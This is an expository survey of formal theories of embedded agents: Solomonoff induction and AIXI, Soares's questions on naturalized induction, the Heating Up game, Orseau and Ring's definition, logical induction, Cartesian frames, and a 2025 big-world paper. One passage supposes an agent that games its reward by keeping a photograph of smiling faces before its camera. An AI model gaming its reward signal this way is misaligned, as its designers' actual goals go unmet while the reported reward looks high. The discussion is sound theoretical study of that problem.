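In each turn the agent receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 for the correct bit scores −0.11, a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69, and certainty about the wrong bit scores minus infinity. The distribution is the simplicity prior, so the agent's total score is

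$$SI(A)=\sum_M 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,S_M(A),$$

where $\langle M\rangle$ is the number of bits needed to specify $M$. Solomonoff induction is the ideal solution to the problem of scoring well on this measure. (The sums can be infinite, but Soares considers them useful for comparing agents anyway.)

In Hutter's problem, the machines take the agent's actions as input and return percepts. The score is the total reward, and the problem includes only environments where this total stays between 0 and 1. The distribution is again the simplicity prior. Shane Legg and Hutter published the resulting weighted sum in 2007 as a "universal measure of intelligence". AIXI is the ideal solution to Hutter's problem.

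*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents AIXI as a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem. Soares agrees that if real agents faced Hutter's problem, little would be left to do except approximate AIXI. He mentions a few minor defects. For example, a version of AIXI that always looks $h$ turns ahead might find a button that subtracts 1 point of reward when pressed, adds 10 points $h$ turns later and subtracts 100 the turn after that. It will press the button forever, because each press appears to gain 9 points but actually loses 91.

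His main objection is that real agents are inside their environments. All three parts of the problem then become unclear, and new difficulties arise. His report raises six questions, the 2015 questions, that a theory of naturalized agents would have to answer:

1. Which worlds are possible, and what does it mean for a world to embed a given algorithm?
2. How should one score an agent's success in such a world?
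3. What is the right simplicity prior over these worlds?
4. How does one locate the agent in a world, and the actions it could have taken?
5. How can an agent reason about a world that is too large for it to compute?
6. How does one read goals about the world, as opposed to goals about observations, off a model of the world?

Soares lists only the first three as open questions of naturalized induction. The others come from his discussion of why Solomonoff's method does not carry over and what changes when the agent also acts.

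### Which worlds, which score, which prior

Testing Solomonoff's predictor on every Turing machine makes sense because the predictor is outside all of them, but testing an embedded agent on all of them would be strange, since almost none runs the agent's program as part of what it does. Soares suggests that the set of worlds might depend on the agent and include only those that embed it, but he found embedding hard to define. If a world must carry out the program exactly as written, a robot whose chip reorders a few instructions is not running its own program. But if any correspondence between physical states and program steps is enough, an ordinary clock embeds every program, because one can draw up a table that pairs each tick with the program's next step. Soares and Fallenstein encounter a similar difficulty in decision theory, where they ask whether a copy of an agent still counts as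 a copy if it is in another programming language or does the same thing only 98% of the time.

The set must also include the real world. The Standard Model of particle physics seems to be computable to any finite precision, which is a reason to choose Turing machines. But the world once looked Newtonian to physicists, and Soares did not want the definition of ideal learning to depend on the physics of 2015. He asks which set definitely contains reality, whatever surprises are still to come, but doesn't propose one. This requirement may be too strict, since nobody can list every possible surprise.

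Scoring is harder because an embedded agent can change what there is to predict. A robot that tapes over its camera will see only black and can predict this with near certainty, so its score in every later turn will be close to zero, the maximum. A robot that builds a telescope learns more but may score worse because its observations are harder to predict. Soares asks whether agents should get credit for building sensors or for making their surroundings more predictable. He also says success is much harder to define when the world can act on the agent's internals and the boundary between agent and world can move.

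Even if every possible world is a program with a definite length, it is not obvious how to weight worlds that contain the agent. Suppose one world takes 10 bits to specify and contains the agent once, while another takes 12 bits and contains a thousand copies of it. By length alone, the one-copy world has four times the weight of the other. If every copy counts separately, the thousand-copy world has 250 times the weight of the one-copy world. If a hypothesis must also specify which copy the agent is, picking out one of the thousand takes about ten more bits. This almost exactly cancels the effect of counting the copies, so the one-copy world is again favored by about four to one.

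Solomonoff's prior works in the last of these ways, because a program that simulates a world must also specify whose observations to print. But this happens only because its hypotheses print observations, and a prior over worlds need not work this way. Soares expected a good formalization to clarify how a reasoner's own existence should affect its beliefs.

### The Heating Up game

Soares uses a game to show that Hutter's framework leaves out some situations an agent could face. The agent stands before a box of ten prizes and can take one of two actions. Action P takes one prize. Action X opens the box and takes all ten, but it requires the agent to reverse a hash, which means finding an input that produces a given output from a function designed to make this search extremely slow. The box also has a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat.

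The outcome depends on how the agent arrives at its action:

| How the agent chooses | Action | Heat | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one prize without further thought | P | low | 1 |
| Tries to reverse the hash, then gives up | P | high | 0 |
| Reverses the hash by brute force | X | high | 0 |
| Has the answer stored in memory | X | low | 10 |

No environment on AIXI's list can produce this table, because each is a program that computes percepts only from the actions it receives. In the table, the agent that chooses P straight away gets a reward of 1, and the agent that chooses P after giving up on reversing the hash gets 0. Both agents take the same action, so an environment on the list must give them the same reward, or the same chance of a reward if it is random. The same argument applies to the two agents that choose X.

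A reader on LessWrong asked why heat could not be an observation, since a computer could have temperature sensors on its hardware and learn which of its actions go with high readings. Soares replied that Legg and Hutter's measure still could not represent the game, because it has no channel through which heat passes from the agent to the environment. An agent with a high score on that measure might do well if someone added the channel, but the score is no reason to expect it. AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, would almost certainly fail, because it cannot consider computing less for a few turns. It carries out the same huge search whatever it ends up doing, so the box would always overheat. It might correctly learn from the sensors that neither P nor X ever wins a prize, but it still could not represent the fact that an agent that thought less would have won one.

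Scoring agents in this game requires finding them in the world and comparing what they did with what they could have done. Whether any program could work out X without overheating depends on the hardware. A deeper difficulty is that the rules of a deterministic world allow a deterministic agent to do exactly one thing, so it is unclear what "would happen" if it did something else. AIXI can run each of its programs on every possible list of actions because the actions come from outside the program. Bridge hypotheses locate the agent's observations in the world but don't specify its alternatives. Question 4 therefore depends on a theory of counterfactual choice, which Soares and Fallenstein list as a separate unsolved problem.

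### A world too large to compute

Solomonoff induction succeeds by being larger than the world it predicts. Limiting it to small worlds does not make it suitable for an embedded agent. A predictor that runs each program for at most $t$ steps per turn takes more than $t$ steps itself, so the programs it runs never include one for the world that contains it. With a million programs and a limit of 1,000 steps, it may need up to a billion steps per turn. Raising the limit to a billion steps means it may need up to a million billion.

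The predictor therefore assigns its own world a probability of exactly zero. No evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying it by a factor that depends on the data. Even if the predictor saw detailed photographs of its own circuits, it could not come to believe in a world where those circuits run.

Soares concludes that an embedded agent must reason about worlds it cannot compute. Standard probability theory doesn't help because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the consequences of every hypothesis it considers. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with a box that contains a Rube Goldberg machine. A ball dropped in at the top comes out through one of two chutes. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner can be unsure which machine is in the box, but once it knows the machine, it must also know which chute the ball will come out of. A person could study the complete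 plans and still not know which chute it will be. This uncertainty about the results of computations one has not run is called logical uncertainty.

One approach is to let the reasoner consider any assignment of true and false to mathematical statements until it finds a contradiction. Someone who has never factored $2^{67}-1$ could treat its being prime as a possibility until they multiply 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. But the reasoner also needs initial probabilities for these assignments. Hutter and others had defined a prior with desirable properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no program can approximate it. Soares thought that a logically uncertain version of Solomonoff induction might work for an embedded agent, but there was no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty to build it on. (MIRI's later work on logical induction addresses this gap.)

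### Finding diamonds in a program

AIXI pursues reward, which is part of what it observes. Soares imagines an agent that receives reward whenever its video input shows smiling faces. It would do very well by keeping a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera. To avoid rewarding such agents, he wants to score an agent by what happens in the world.

His example of a simple goal is making diamond. The agent's score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. But if the agent's model of the world is a program, someone has to find the atoms in that program, a problem called ontology identification. A program that predicts the real world in detail probably contains something that corresponds to atoms, but it may not be labeled.

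Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why we have no general rule for reading such programs. We know what the outputs of AIXI's programs mean because AIXI compares them with the signal from its camera, but the rest of each program is a black box. In an extreme case, a program might predict the camera well by simulating a universe where a superintelligent civilization has evolved and is trying to guess the camera's next bit. To count real diamonds with this program, we would have to find the civilization, decode its thoughts, and hope that it had worked out how many diamonds there are.

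Designers could instead allow only hypotheses in a format they understand. Arbital describes an agent whose hypotheses are all universes of classical atoms, in which every carbon atom is marked with the number 6 and a fixed rule turns simulated light into camera images. The agent can then measure diamond by counting 6s bound to four other 6s. But it will eventually see experiments showing that real atoms have parts, and it has no hypothesis in which carbon is made of protons, neutrons and electrons. Its simplest remaining hypothesis is a universe of classical atoms containing a gigantic computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the camera. The agent will then try to make diamond in the universe outside that computer and ignore the diamonds in our own.

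We would want the agent to conclude that the word "carbon" had always referred to nuclei with six protons. According to Arbital, nobody had even a candidate formula for redefining goals in this way. Some cases also require a value judgement, such as whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon.

Arbital's imaginary agent has an indestructible computer and a fixed link between the world and its observations, so Question 6 is a problem even for an agent outside its world. An embedded agent that only made predictions could ignore the question. It belongs to the problem of acting well and is not strictly part of naturalized induction.

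The reader who asked about heat also questioned the need to find diamonds in a model. The reader argued that an agent can base its decisions only on its observations, so its goal could be defined as a function of its observations and actions. An agent that fools its own camera would then just have the wrong function. Soares answered that a function that values diamond would have to infer the state of the world from the observations and then count the diamond in it. He considered that "most of an AGI" rather than a value function.

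### Orseau and Ring's earlier definition

Orseau and Ring attempted a formal definition before MIRI did. Their *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) presents what they call the first formal measure of intelligence for agents fully embedded in their environment. They derive it from Legg's version of the universal measure in two stages. First, they move the agent's program and memory into the environment, which can read and overwrite them, while an outside computer with unlimited power still runs the program. In this setting, no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that detects its code and gives it a reward of 0 forever, while giving every other agent 1. Then they remove the outside computer, so the environment has to run the agent like everything else.

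What remains of the agent at time $t$ is a string of bits $\pi_t$ somewhere in the environment. Its value, given its earlier states $\pi_{<t}$, is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of possible agents, and $\rho$ gives the probability that the environment turns the agent into $\pi_t$. The utility $u$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the whole sequence of states so far, and the discount $\gamma_t$ determines how much utility at time $t$ counts. For each possible next state, the formula adds its discounted utility to the value of everything that may follow, then averages over these states. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value among those no longer than some limit $\tilde l$, which corresponds to the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. The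 limit applies only to the initial program, and the environment can let the agent grow afterwards.

Orseau and Ring give an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent is a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Small moving patterns called gliders can enter from outside and destroy the heart. Suppose a program that stays still has a 50% chance of keeping its heart at each step, a program that dodges gliders has a 90% chance, and $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$. The program that stays still then has a value of $\tfrac14\cdot0.5+\tfrac18\cdot0.5^2+\cdots$, or about 0.17. The same sum with 0.9 in place of 0.5 is about 0.41, so the programmers should choose the program that dodges.

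The definition has no separate actions or percepts. The programmers choose the initial program, and the environment determines what happens next. This makes the Heating Up game easy to express. $\rho$ would describe the box, the thermometer and the agent's processor, and $u$ would count prizes. Programs that overheat would get a low value. The definition also avoids having to define what an agent could have done, because it compares only programs the programmers could have written. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may soon disappear. After the first step, $\pi_t$ is just a window on part of the environment, and the window may even cover all of it. The goal could then be to switch on as many cells as possible anywhere in the grid.

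But the chances of 50% and 90% in the example are invented. In a real application, $\rho$ would have to describe what our universe would do with every program that anyone might install in it. Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight into" $\rho$. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that their framework has no equations for computing it, because they assume nothing about how the agent observes its environment. Soares objects that the definition explains little about naturalized induction because it requires a $\rho$ that already characterizes our beliefs about the environment, and a theory of induction is supposed to explain what those beliefs should be.

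Orseau and Ring give a partial answer. Earlier in their derivation, they suggest using a universal distribution like Solomonoff's for $\rho$, biased by whatever the programmers know. But that prior would be the programmers', and Orseau and Ring note that the programmers are part of the environment too. We would still need to know how someone inside the world should arrive at a prior.

Wyeth and Hutter think the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness but makes too few assumptions to be a convincing theory of intelligence. This is compatible with Soares's complaint that the framework presupposes the prior. If $\rho$ can be anything, every program is optimal in some environment, such as one that preserves that program's heart and destroys all others. One can't prove anything general about what good agents do until someone specifies $\rho$.

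*Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, a LessWrong post that Soares recommends as further reading, tries to supply a prior. Its author argues that nobody can program a machine without at least a guess about how it works, so the prior should include a rough "innate model" of a universe with the agent in it. A hypothesis $H$ of $L(H)$ bits has weight

$$2^{-L(H)}\bigl(1-e^{-T(H)/\tau}\bigr),$$

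where $T(H)$ is how long the hypothetical universe behaves as the innate model says, and $\tau$ is roughly how long the designers expect that model to hold. A hypothesis that contradicts the innate model from the start has weight zero. One that agrees with it for a time $\tau$ keeps 63% of its ordinary simplicity weight, and one that always agrees keeps all of it.

The metric also needs a rule for finding the agent's program in the universe and a utility function over the universe's whole history. Thinking takes time and has side effects in this universe, so, as in the Heating Up game, one cannot judge an agent's choices separately from the thinking that produces them. The designers have to supply the innate model, the timescale and the rule for finding the agent, so much of the answer to questions 1, 3 and 4 comes from them and not from the theory. A follow-up post from March 2014 describes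 problems with the metric and replaces it with another. In January 2015, Soares still described naturalized induction as "not yet well understood".

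## The 2018 restatement as embedded agency

In late 2018, MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant published a series of illustrated posts that treated naturalized induction as part of a larger problem they called embedded agency. The part about learning, *Embedded World-Models*, came out in November. They later turned the series into a paper, *Embedded Agency* (2019), which they describe as an informal survey of obstacles.

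The survey contrasts two characters. Alexei is a video-game player, the kind people compare AIXI to. For him, the game is a function from button presses to pixels, and he never has to think about himself. His mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing, and once he knows which one it is, he knows what any sequence of presses would do.

Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her action is a fact about that world, and since she will take only one, it is unclear what it means to choose it over the others. The world is too big to fit in her mind. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so she can improve or damage herself, and there may be copies of her elsewhere.

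Demski and Garrabrant feel that they understand Alexei and want to understand Emmy equally well. They divide the problem into four parts and warn that the parts overlap. Decision theory is about how Emmy can compare actions when the world is not a function of what she does. Embedded world-models are models of the world, Emmy included, that are small enough for her to hold. Robust delegation is about how she can trust a smarter successor, or her own future self, to pursue her goals. Subsystem alignment is about preventing parts of her own mind, such as a process she started to reach a subgoal, from working against the whole.

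Naturalized induction is one of seven topics under embedded world-models. Demski and Garrabrant define it narrowly, as learning world-models that include the agent itself, and cover it in only a few paragraphs. Most of the other six topics also concern learning from inside the world.

### A model smaller than the world

An agent that modelled its world in every detail would need a complete model of itself, which would have to be as big as the agent. A reader of the forum version of *Embedded World-Models* asked why the agent couldn't use a rough model of itself instead. People seem to do this when they predict how a conversation will go by imagining what a reasonable person would say. The reply was that the agent could, but it would then have to reason approximately about the results of its own computations, which involves logical uncertainty.

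Realizability fails if no hypothesis small enough for the agent is true, but Demski and Garrabrant first point out that a bound on the agent's prediction loss still holds. One can think of a Bayesian's hypotheses as experts, and of their weights as the trust placed in each. By dominance, the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of an expert with initial weight $w$ by at most $\ln(1/w)$, even if none of the experts is right. Solomonoff's predictor therefore does nearly as well as any computable predictor, even in an uncomputable world. For this reason, Demski and Garrabrant think one should say that AIXI assumes only that the algorithms it competes with are computable, not that the world is.

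This guarantee covers predictions, but the known results about AIXI's actions all require realizability. AIXI is optimal on average almost by definition. A variant that uses Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acts for a while as if it were true. This variant is optimal in the long run, in a certain sense, for every environment on the list. Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody knows whether AIXI acts well in an environment that isn't on the list.

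A bound on total loss doesn't rule out other errors, even for a pure predictor. Without realizability, the posterior may swing back and forth forever, and events the predictor gives a 70% probability may not happen 70% of the time. Estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure may also be wrong.

A coin is enough to show some of these errors. Suppose a predictor has two hypotheses of equal weight, that the coin lands heads 2/3 of the time and that it lands heads 1/3 of the time. In fact the coin is fair. A head is twice as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, so it doubles the odds in favor of the first. A tail halves them. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails,

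$$\log\frac{P(\text{2/3}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{1/3}\mid\text{data})}=(h-t)\log 2.$$

Each toss moves the log-odds up or down by $\log 2$ with equal probability. This is a symmetric random walk, which with probability 1 passes every level infinitely often, so the posterior never converges. The predictor assigns more than 99.9% probability to the first hypothesis whenever heads are ten ahead, and to the second whenever tails are ten ahead.

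More data makes the problem worse, because the typical lead grows as the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 94% chance that the odds are at least 256 to 1 in favor of one hypothesis or the other, although both are false. While the predictor strongly favors the first hypothesis, it gives heads a probability of about 2/3, but only half of the tosses land heads. It would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next toss is heads, losing 10 cents on average each time.

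The bound on its loss still holds. The predictor never does worse than either hypothesis by more than $\ln 2$ in total. But in the long run each hypothesis loses about 0.059 more per toss than someone who always says 1/2, so the predictor falls further and further behind. We could repair this example by adding the hypothesis of a fair coin. An embedded agent often cannot add the truth to its list, because the truth is too large. (Infra-Bayesianism, a later theory, uses hypotheses that describe only some features of the world and leave the rest open.)

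### Self-reference, levels and ontologies

Adding hypotheses does not help when the world reacts to the agent's beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Whatever the map shows is therefore false, as in the liar paradox.

Rock-paper-scissors leads to the same problem if both players want to win and each can predict the other. Game theorists resolve it with a Nash equilibrium, in which each player picks each move with probability 1/3 and neither can gain by changing strategy. But this solution requires the players to be told what their world is like, whereas an agent like AIXI is supposed to learn this. Reflective oracles extend the solution to agents that learn, but only by giving them unlimited computing power.

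An agent that has no room for an exact model must use coarse ones, which describe tables and chairs instead of atoms, and switch to a finer one when it needs to. Standard probability theory offers little guidance on when to switch or how to translate between models, and it doesn't explain what to do when they disagree. For example, a model of traffic as a fluid and a model that tracks every driver may differ about whether a jam will form. The disagreement may be harmless, since the fluid model is only an approximation, or it may mean that one of the models is wrong. A reader added that some useful models can't be ordered from coarse to fine. One can group people into families, organizations or ideologies, and none of these groupings is a finer version of another.

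In a change of ontology, the agent's new and better model no longer contains the things the agent cares about. Soares and Arbital had discussed this problem as one of finding diamonds in a program. Demski and Garrabrant observe that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, which is why a revolution in physics leaves their values intact. People still cared about their friends, for example, after physicists gave up classical atoms. The same reader suggested that an agent could keep the model in which its values were first defined and add new models beside it. This seems sensible as long as the old model remains a fair approximation, but it doesn't help someone whose chief aim is to please a god who turns out not to exist. Demski and Garrabrant have no account of what should happen to values when a high-level model changes radically.

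Demski and Garrabrant also have doubts about bridge hypotheses. Babies don't seem to learn by forming a theory of the universe separately from what they know by introspection and then connecting the two. Each hypothesis also describes a world as if from outside, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel called a "view from nowhere", and this is an odd starting point for an agent that is always inside the world. They don't propose a replacement.

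### What changed from 2015

The survey covers most of the 2015 questions. Locating the agent's possible actions falls under decision theory, reasoning about a world too large to compute falls under realizability and logical uncertainty, and reading goals off a model falls under changes of ontology. The survey adds that these difficulties all arise because the agent is part of its world. It also clarifies which Bayesian guarantees fail and which survive.

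Demski and Garrabrant dropped Soares's demand for a measure that would give every agent a single number. They object that Orseau and Ring's definition scores agents from the point of view of a designer who examines reality from outside and then selects an agent to put in it. Emmy cannot step outside her universe to work out how to think. They want a theory of rational belief for reasoners in her position, with foundations as strong as those Bayesianism gives Alexei.

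This is a fair objection to one kind of score, but without any score, proposals are harder to compare. Solomonoff's problem has a definite solution because it has a definite measure of success. Researchers can check a proposal about embedded agents against each obstacle in the survey, but if one proposal overcomes self-reference and another overcomes logical uncertainty, the survey provides no way to decide which is closer to a solution.

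### Logical induction

An agent can be smaller than its world and still have a correct description of it, such as the rules of the Game of Life and the starting grid. It then faces logical uncertainty, because it can work out only a little of what the description implies.

As Soares pointed out, standard probability theory does not allow for this. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That is then a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

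Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough mathematical theory. So if an agent starts with imperfect, computable probabilities and updates them whenever someone proves a theorem, none of its hypotheses is correct, as with the coin. Demski and Garrabrant report that the agent's beliefs swing wildly as the proofs come in.

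The main tool available to them was logical induction. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the result on his blog as a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures" (*Stuff That’s Happened*). A share in a sentence $\phi$ is worth \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. On day $n$ the reasoner states a price $P_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 and must buy or sell at that price. A slow deductive process, such as a program that searches for proofs, outputs more theorems every day.

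A trader is a rule that decides each day, from the prices so far, how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. On day $n$, the trader's cash and shares have a value under each assignment of true or false to the sentences that is compatible, by simple logic, with the theorems published by then. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader exploits its prices using a strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that the time it needs on day $n$ is at most a constant times some fixed power of $n$.

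For example, suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears, some assignments still make it false. If it appears on day 10, the trader's worst value before then is −\$4.50, the cost of nine shares. On day 10 the trader owns ten shares that cost \$5 and are worth \$10, a gain of \$5. By day 1,000 the gain is \$500. The trader's losses never exceed \$4.50, while its gains grow without limit, so this reasoner is not a logical inductor.

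A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the theory proves "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but cannot prove either one. Ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents cost \$5. Once "$\phi$ or $\psi$" has been proved, every remaining truth assignment makes at least one of them true, so the shares are worth at least \$10. A logical inductor must eventually correct such prices.

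Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm combines all the efficient traders, each with a limited budget, into one trading firm. Every day the algorithm searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

They prove many other properties by describing a trader who would profit if the property failed. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price converges. A logical inductor also learns some patterns long before it sees the proofs. Suppose a program can quickly write out a series of theorems whose proofs take 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and so on. If the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy at that price and wait for the proof. The prices on day $n$ must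 therefore approach \$1, even though the wait for each proof keeps growing. Where there is no pattern to find, the inductor learns frequencies. If the distant digits of π are in fact hard to predict, it eventually gives "the $n$th digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%.

Logical inductors can also reason about themselves, because the sentences can refer to programs, including the one that sets the prices. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day $n$ is below 50 cents". At 30 cents it is true and buyers gain. At 50 or 70 cents it is false and sellers gain. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there might be no price at which the market balanced. The definition therefore requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader who buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. The prices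 of these sentences converge to 50 cents. (Someone whose beliefs could be read by a brain scanner might respond similarly to a prediction about their own confidence.)

Logical induction is also connected to Solomonoff induction. Symbols $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ can be added to the theory, with no axioms about them, to represent a stream of observations. The final prices of sentences about this stream dominate Solomonoff's universal distribution $M$, so a logical inductor with unlimited time would predict observations at least as well as Solomonoff's predictor, up to a constant.

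### What logical induction leaves out

Unlike AIXI, a logical inductor is an ordinary program, so a computable world can contain one. But it is very slow, because computing its prices must take longer than polynomial time. Otherwise, an efficient trader could compute them in advance and know each day whether the price of the sentence about its own price would be below 50 cents. The trader could then buy or sell a fixed number of shares accordingly, gaining at least 50 cents per share, and could limit its risk by waiting for each bet to be settled before making the next.

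Nor can we say in general how long the algorithm takes to become accurate. Suppose a program could give a deadline for any sentence and any margin, such that if the sentence is provable, its price stays within that margin of \$1 after the deadline. Given a sentence, we could search for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. If the sentence is provable, we would eventually find the proof. If it isn't, Garrabrant and colleagues show that its final price is below \$1, so we would eventually find a missed deadline. The search would always end and tell us whether the sentence is provable. No program can do that for every sentence, so no program can give these deadlines. Bounds may exist for special cases, but Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical".

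It also makes no decisions, not even about which questions to think about. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add in a shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that it is unclear whether its beliefs about impossible suppositions are any good. Emmy needs such beliefs if she can prove that she will take one action and wants to know what would happen if she took another.

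A logical inductor can have accurate beliefs about its own program's outputs, but the logical induction criterion does not connect that program to a physical object, which naturalized induction also requires. Suppose the inductor is considering a theory of physics in which two computers in different cities, each with a camera, run its program. The criterion does not determine which camera its observations come from, or what would count as running the program.

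One reader of *Embedded World-Models* objected more generally that theories of ideal reasoning often begin with a set of practical strategies and then recommend searching through all of them for the best, which is not itself a practical strategy. Solomonoff's predictor combines all computable predictors but is not computable, and the logical induction algorithm cannot be exploited by any polynomial-time trader but takes longer than polynomial time to run. Any averaging or weighing of models that a real machine can do is already part of some strategy in the set, so the ideal describes only the extra advantage of doing what no real machine can. In the reader's comparison, a strong chess player does not approximate the rule "consult all possible players and weight their moves by past performance", even if the resulting moves are much the same.

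Someone replied with the example of chess programs, which cannot search the whole game, so they look a few moves ahead and roughly evaluate the position. The first reader answered that there are many ways to approximate the same ideal, some much better than others, just as some series for π converge faster than others. The ideal alone does not explain why a particular approximation is good.

This is a good reason not to expect engineering advice from logical induction, and Demski and Garrabrant weren't looking for any. They compare themselves to a theorist who studies an abstract model to understand a problem and doesn't intend to run it. But they criticized AIXI for defining rationality with an agent much bigger than its world, and a weaker version of that criticism applies to a logical inductor, which has to be slower than every trader it is protected against.

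### Cartesian frames

In 2020 Garrabrant published a series of posts on Cartesian frames, which describe the boundary between agent and world without assuming that there is only one place to draw it. A Cartesian frame starts with a set of possible worlds. It consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair. One can write it as a table. Here is one for a room with a heater, controlled by a thermostat, and a window, controlled by a person:

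| | Window open | Window shut |
|---|---|---|
| **Heater on** | world 1 | world 2 |
| **Heater off** | world 3 | world 4 |

The thermostat is the agent here, and its options are the rows. If we swap rows and columns, the person becomes the agent and the thermostat becomes part of the environment. We could also treat the two as a single agent with four options, in an environment with only one option. The four possible worlds are the same in each case, so where we draw the boundary between agent and environment is a choice about how to describe them.

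A frame represents observation through the agent's options rather than through a separate channel. The agent can observe whether a condition holds if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that acts like the first when the condition holds and like the second when it doesn't. The thermostat in the table cannot observe whether the window is open, but it could if it had two more options, "on if the window is open, otherwise off" and the reverse.

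In a Cartesian frame, no agent can both observe a fact and fully control it. Suppose the thermostat could both observe whether the heater is on and fully control it. It would then have an option that turns the heater off if it is on and on if it is off. No possible world fits that option, because the heater would have to be on exactly when it is off. AIXI's formula separates actions from percepts by definition, whereas part of this separation can be derived in a Cartesian frame.

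Cartesian frames are a language for describing agents, with no theory of learning, no probabilities, and no limits on computation. They also take the agent's options as given, so they do not explain what it means for a deterministic agent to have been able to act differently.

### An agent simulated by its world

More recently, researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, have reached the problem from another direction. According to the big world hypothesis, the world is so much larger than any agent that the agent should never expect to finish learning, and it does better to keep adapting its limited model to what it currently faces. Researchers had usually represented this by limiting the agent's memory or computing power. In December 2025, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues instead derived the limit from the fact that the world has to simulate the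 agent (*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*).

Their world is an unlimited collection of cells, each holding one of finitely many symbols, and all but finitely many cells are blank. It is universal, meaning that it can run any algorithm, and local, meaning that each cell changes according to the same rule and depends only on a fixed, finite neighbourhood. In the Game of Life, which is one such world, a cell's state after one step depends on the current states of the cell and its eight neighbours, and its state after two steps depends on the five-by-five block centred on it. Over one step, a ten-by-ten block of cells depends on itself and the ring of 44 cells around it.

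The agent is a finite part of this world. It has input, output and internal cells, a function that determines its output and another that updates its internal state. Suppose the inputs consist of everything outside the internal cells that can affect them within a certain number of steps. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent is then equivalent to a standard reinforcement learner that sees only part of its environment's state. The Cartesian boundary thus reappears as a property of certain regions of the world. It is less restrictive than AIXI's, because a glider that wrecks the agent is an input like any other and puts the internal cells into a wrecked state. Because the agent has finitely many internal cells, there are always some patterns of behaviour it can't produce.

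Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a score, which they call interactivity. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops, and let $K(x\mid y)$ be the length of the shortest program that does so when given $y$. If $b_{\text{past}}$ is the agent's record of inputs and outputs so far and $b_{\text{future}}$ is its record over the next $T$ steps, its interactivity is

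$$K(b_{\text{future}})-K(b_{\text{future}}\mid b_{\text{past}}).$$

To score well on interactivity, an agent needs a future that is complex but predictable from its past. An agent whose record is all zeros scores close to nothing because its future is simple, as does one that produces 1,000 fresh random bits, because its past doesn't help predict them. Lewandowski and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the highest possible interactivity, both of which depend on the agent's capacity. They also propose, in a thesis they call speculative, that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting.

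This thesis is doubtful under the exact definition. An agent that stored 1,000 random bits and repeated them forever would score nearly 1,000 over any 1,000 steps after the first cycle, without learning anything new. A larger agent could store more bits and score higher, in line with the theorem.

No program can compute $K$ in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use a different measure in practice. The agent has a predictor of its own future inputs and outputs. Its score is the total squared error this predictor would make if it stopped learning now, minus the total it would make if it kept learning. If the frozen predictor's error is 10 and the learning predictor's is 4, the score is 6. They prove that an agent maximizing this score is limited by its capacity, and that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. The second result follows largely from the definition, because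 a predictor that stops learning makes the same errors as its frozen copy and so scores zero.

In their experiments, the agent observed only its own actions and had to keep producing sequences that its predictor could learn but had not yet learned. They compared two kinds of neural network for choosing the actions. Deep linear networks maintained a high score and produced slowly changing waves. Networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear component, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Making the linear networks wider raised the score slightly, and making them deeper raised it a lot. The predictor was also linear, which may have favored linear networks, so it is unclear how far the comparison extends to other tasks.

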